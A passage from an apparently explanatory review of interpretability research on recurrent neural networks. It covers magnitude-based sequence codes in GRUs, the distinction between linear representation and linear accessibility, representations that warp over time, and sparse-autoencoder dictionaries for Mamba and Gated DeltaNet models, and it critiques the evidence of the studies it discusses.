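| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% | 1% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% | 31% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% | 89% |
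| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |

In networks with 48 or 64 units, only the magnitude edits worked. In those with 512 or more, each position had its own subspace. With 256 units, being able to read a representation again did not mean being able to change it. A linear probe could usually read the whole sequence, but replacing one subspace per position rarely worked, probably because each symbol belonged to two pairs.

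The magnitude edits also worked in large networks, so their success alone does not prove that a network uses this code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that giving each unit its own scale made the edits flexible enough to imitate the large networks' gates. The case for the small networks therefore also depends on other evidence. In networks with 64 units, a nonlinear probe that read all the symbols at once was only 4% accurate, while one that subtracted each symbol before reading the next was 97% accurate. When a control removed most of the scale's flexibility to change with position, the success rate of the edits fell from 87% to 21%.

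The gates' behaviour fits this account. In a network with 1,024 units, the gates closed abruptly and at different positions for different units, so different groups of units kept different symbols. The subspace for each position lined up with the units, as expected if gates favour the aligned code. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered at a smaller scale than the one before.

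### Why the small networks used magnitudes

A shortage of units is part of the explanation. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, while a magnitude code needs only 30 directions. But 64 units are enough for a linear code. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks of this size without feeding their outputs back, the networks repeated every sequence correctly, and replacing the subspaces for pairs worked 95% of the time. Without feedback, networks of all sizes failed to learn the magnitude code, because a network has to know which symbol it has just output before it can subtract it.

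The code suits recall in a fixed order, but the network cannot go straight to the fifth symbol. The code also requires numerical precision, because later symbols are stored at much smaller scales. In a toy model built by Csordás and colleagues, each scale is 0.4 times the previous one, so the ninth symbol has a scale of about 0.0007. The factor has to be below 0.5 so that all the later symbols together never outweigh the current one. The GRUs still worked with 16-bit numbers, possibly because many units stored redundant copies. Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs, and perhaps language models, could learn the same code, but they did not test this.

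### Representing a feature and reading it

Whether the magnitude code is nonlinear depends on the definition of linearity. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means the hidden state is a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means a linear probe can recover each value.

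The two-unit code meets the first condition. If "D in second place" counts as a feature with the vector (0, −0.1), then every state is a sum of such vectors. But the code fails the second condition. Garg and colleagues show that two features' vectors can overlap as long as each feature's probe is nearly at right angles to the other's vector. Here, "D in first place" and "D in second place" have parallel vectors, so a probe nearly at right angles to one is also nearly at right angles to the other.

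Csordás and colleagues count this as a counterexample because they think a linear code must give each position its own subspace. Someone looking for the subspace that holds the second symbol won't find one, whichever definition they use. In the trained GRUs, however, the vectors may not be exactly parallel, because the scale can change at a different rate in each unit.

### Memories that change shape

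Even when a variable has directions of its own, its representation can change over time. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) trained recurrent networks to remember two angles, presented one after the other, and reproduce them in order after a delay of varying length. During the delay, the possible hidden states form a torus, like the surface of a doughnut, with one coordinate for each angle.

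The network could recall the items separately by turning the representation so that the output weights pick up one item at a time, or by compressing the item it does not currently need. Compression would shorten ∂h/∂θᵢ, whose length measures how far the hidden state moves when a remembered angle θᵢ changes slightly. These lengths stayed fairly stable during the delay. During recall, the representation of the item not being recalled shrank relative to the other, and the output weights became better aligned with the item being recalled, so the networks used both methods.

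Compression could easily mislead an experimenter. Suppose the two items occupy separate circles in four dimensions:

h = (r₁ cos θ₁, r₁ sin θ₁, r₂ cos θ₂, r₂ sin θ₂)

Both radii are 1 during the delay, and r₂ drops to 0.2 while the network recalls the first item. A linear probe fitted during the delay would then pick up only a fifth of the second item's signal. The experimenter might think the network is forgetting the second item, although the network is about to recall it correctly.

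A torus made of two independent circles has no curvature in the sense that Pellegrino and Chadwick measured, but the tori in their trained networks had positive curvature in some places and negative in others. How finely a network distinguished values of one item must therefore have depended on the other item.

Similar compression appeared in a task where a context signal determined which of two noisy inputs mattered. At first, the hidden state was about equally sensitive to both inputs. By the time of the decision, it hardly depended on the irrelevant one. The sensitivities of individual units roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests a distributed code rather than a separate group of units for each input.

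These results do not contradict even the strong version of the linear hypothesis, because the items may still have separate subspaces at any given moment.

### Sparse dictionaries for recurrent language models

In the copying tasks, researchers knew which variables to look for. In language models they often do not, so they use sparse autoencoders to learn a dictionary of directions from the activations. For an activation vector x, a sparse autoencoder computes

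fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) and x′ = Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training brings the reconstruction x′ close to x while keeping most fᵢ at zero, so each dᵢ is a candidate feature direction that is active only occasionally.

In Mamba, a recurrent language model based on a state space model, this method can be applied to the recurrent state or the residual stream. The recurrent state carries memory from one token (a word or part of a word) to the next, while the residual stream is the vector that each layer passes to the next layer. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used the residual stream to compare Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of similar size. A transformer has no recurrent state and accesses earlier tokens directly.

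For each feature in Pythia's dictionaries, Wang and colleagues found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two separately trained copies of Pythia and 0.81 between two sets of dictionaries for the same Pythia. When they compared single units, they found almost no similarity between the architectures. The two models therefore seem to share many directions but hardly any units. However, the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to individual tokens, so the result is weaker for complex concepts.

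They also found that Mamba often writes information about a token into its recurrent state one step late, when it processes the next token. An experimenter who blocked only the update at the token itself could miss the memory.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a feature in a smaller Pythia model. This claim is much weaker than it sounds. They measured overlap as the number of tokens on which both features were active, divided by the number on which at least one was. The best match had an overlap of only 0.41, and they chose the cut-off for "aligned", 0.35, after seeing the results. Each Mamba feature could also match any of 32,768 Pythia features, and they don't report how much overlap chance would produce.

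One Mamba feature with a weaker match in Pythia responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in foreign words. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited recurrent state made it combine these patterns. But Mamba's dictionary had fewer than half as many features as Pythia's, which could also explain the mixture. The researchers also examined only one such pair in detail.

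### Dictionaries for the recurrent state itself

In several newer models, the recurrent state is a matrix. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, each token adds a matrix of the form kvᵀ to the state, where k and v are vectors. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) learned dictionaries whose elements have the same form, so one element can replace one update.

Young tested them on a small Qwen language model by replacing an update with the most active dictionary element and comparing the model's final predictions with the original ones. On 92.4% of 4,851 tokens, this disturbed the predictions less than deleting the update did. This is a fairly weak test, since an element can disturb the predictions less than deletion does and still be a poor substitute. In one layer, the median disturbance was 0.40 with the learned element, 1.09 with no update and 2.02 with a random element.

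The same test succeeded 88.1% of the time in Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba with a different form of update. In a larger Qwen model, it succeeded only 48% of the time, which is about chance level, even though the dictionary reconstructed the state more accurately than in the small model. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the dictionary's elements correspond to what the model writes.

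The individual elements also depended on how dictionary training started. Two dictionaries trained on the same model shared fewer than 1% of their elements. One element responded to punctuation next to the numbers in lists. Such an element may describe part of what the state contains, but it would be risky to treat it as the model's own unit of memory.

### What a dictionary can miss

According to Garg and colleagues, sparse autoencoders assume both linear representation and linear accessibility. The two-unit magnitude code shows what can happen when the second assumption is false. A dictionary with the directions A, B, C and D reconstructs every state exactly, but its activations do not separate the positions:

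| Sequence | Hidden state | Active dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
| A, D, D | (1, −0.11) | A at 1, D at 0.11 |
| A, C, D | (0.9, −0.01) | A at 0.9, D at 0.01 |

In the first sequence, the two Ds merge into a single activation. In the second, C is missing from the list because it only lowers the activation of A from 1 to 0.9. An experimenter who recorded only which elements were active, as Nagaraj and colleagues did, would find A and D in both cases, because the sequences differ only in the sizes of the activations.
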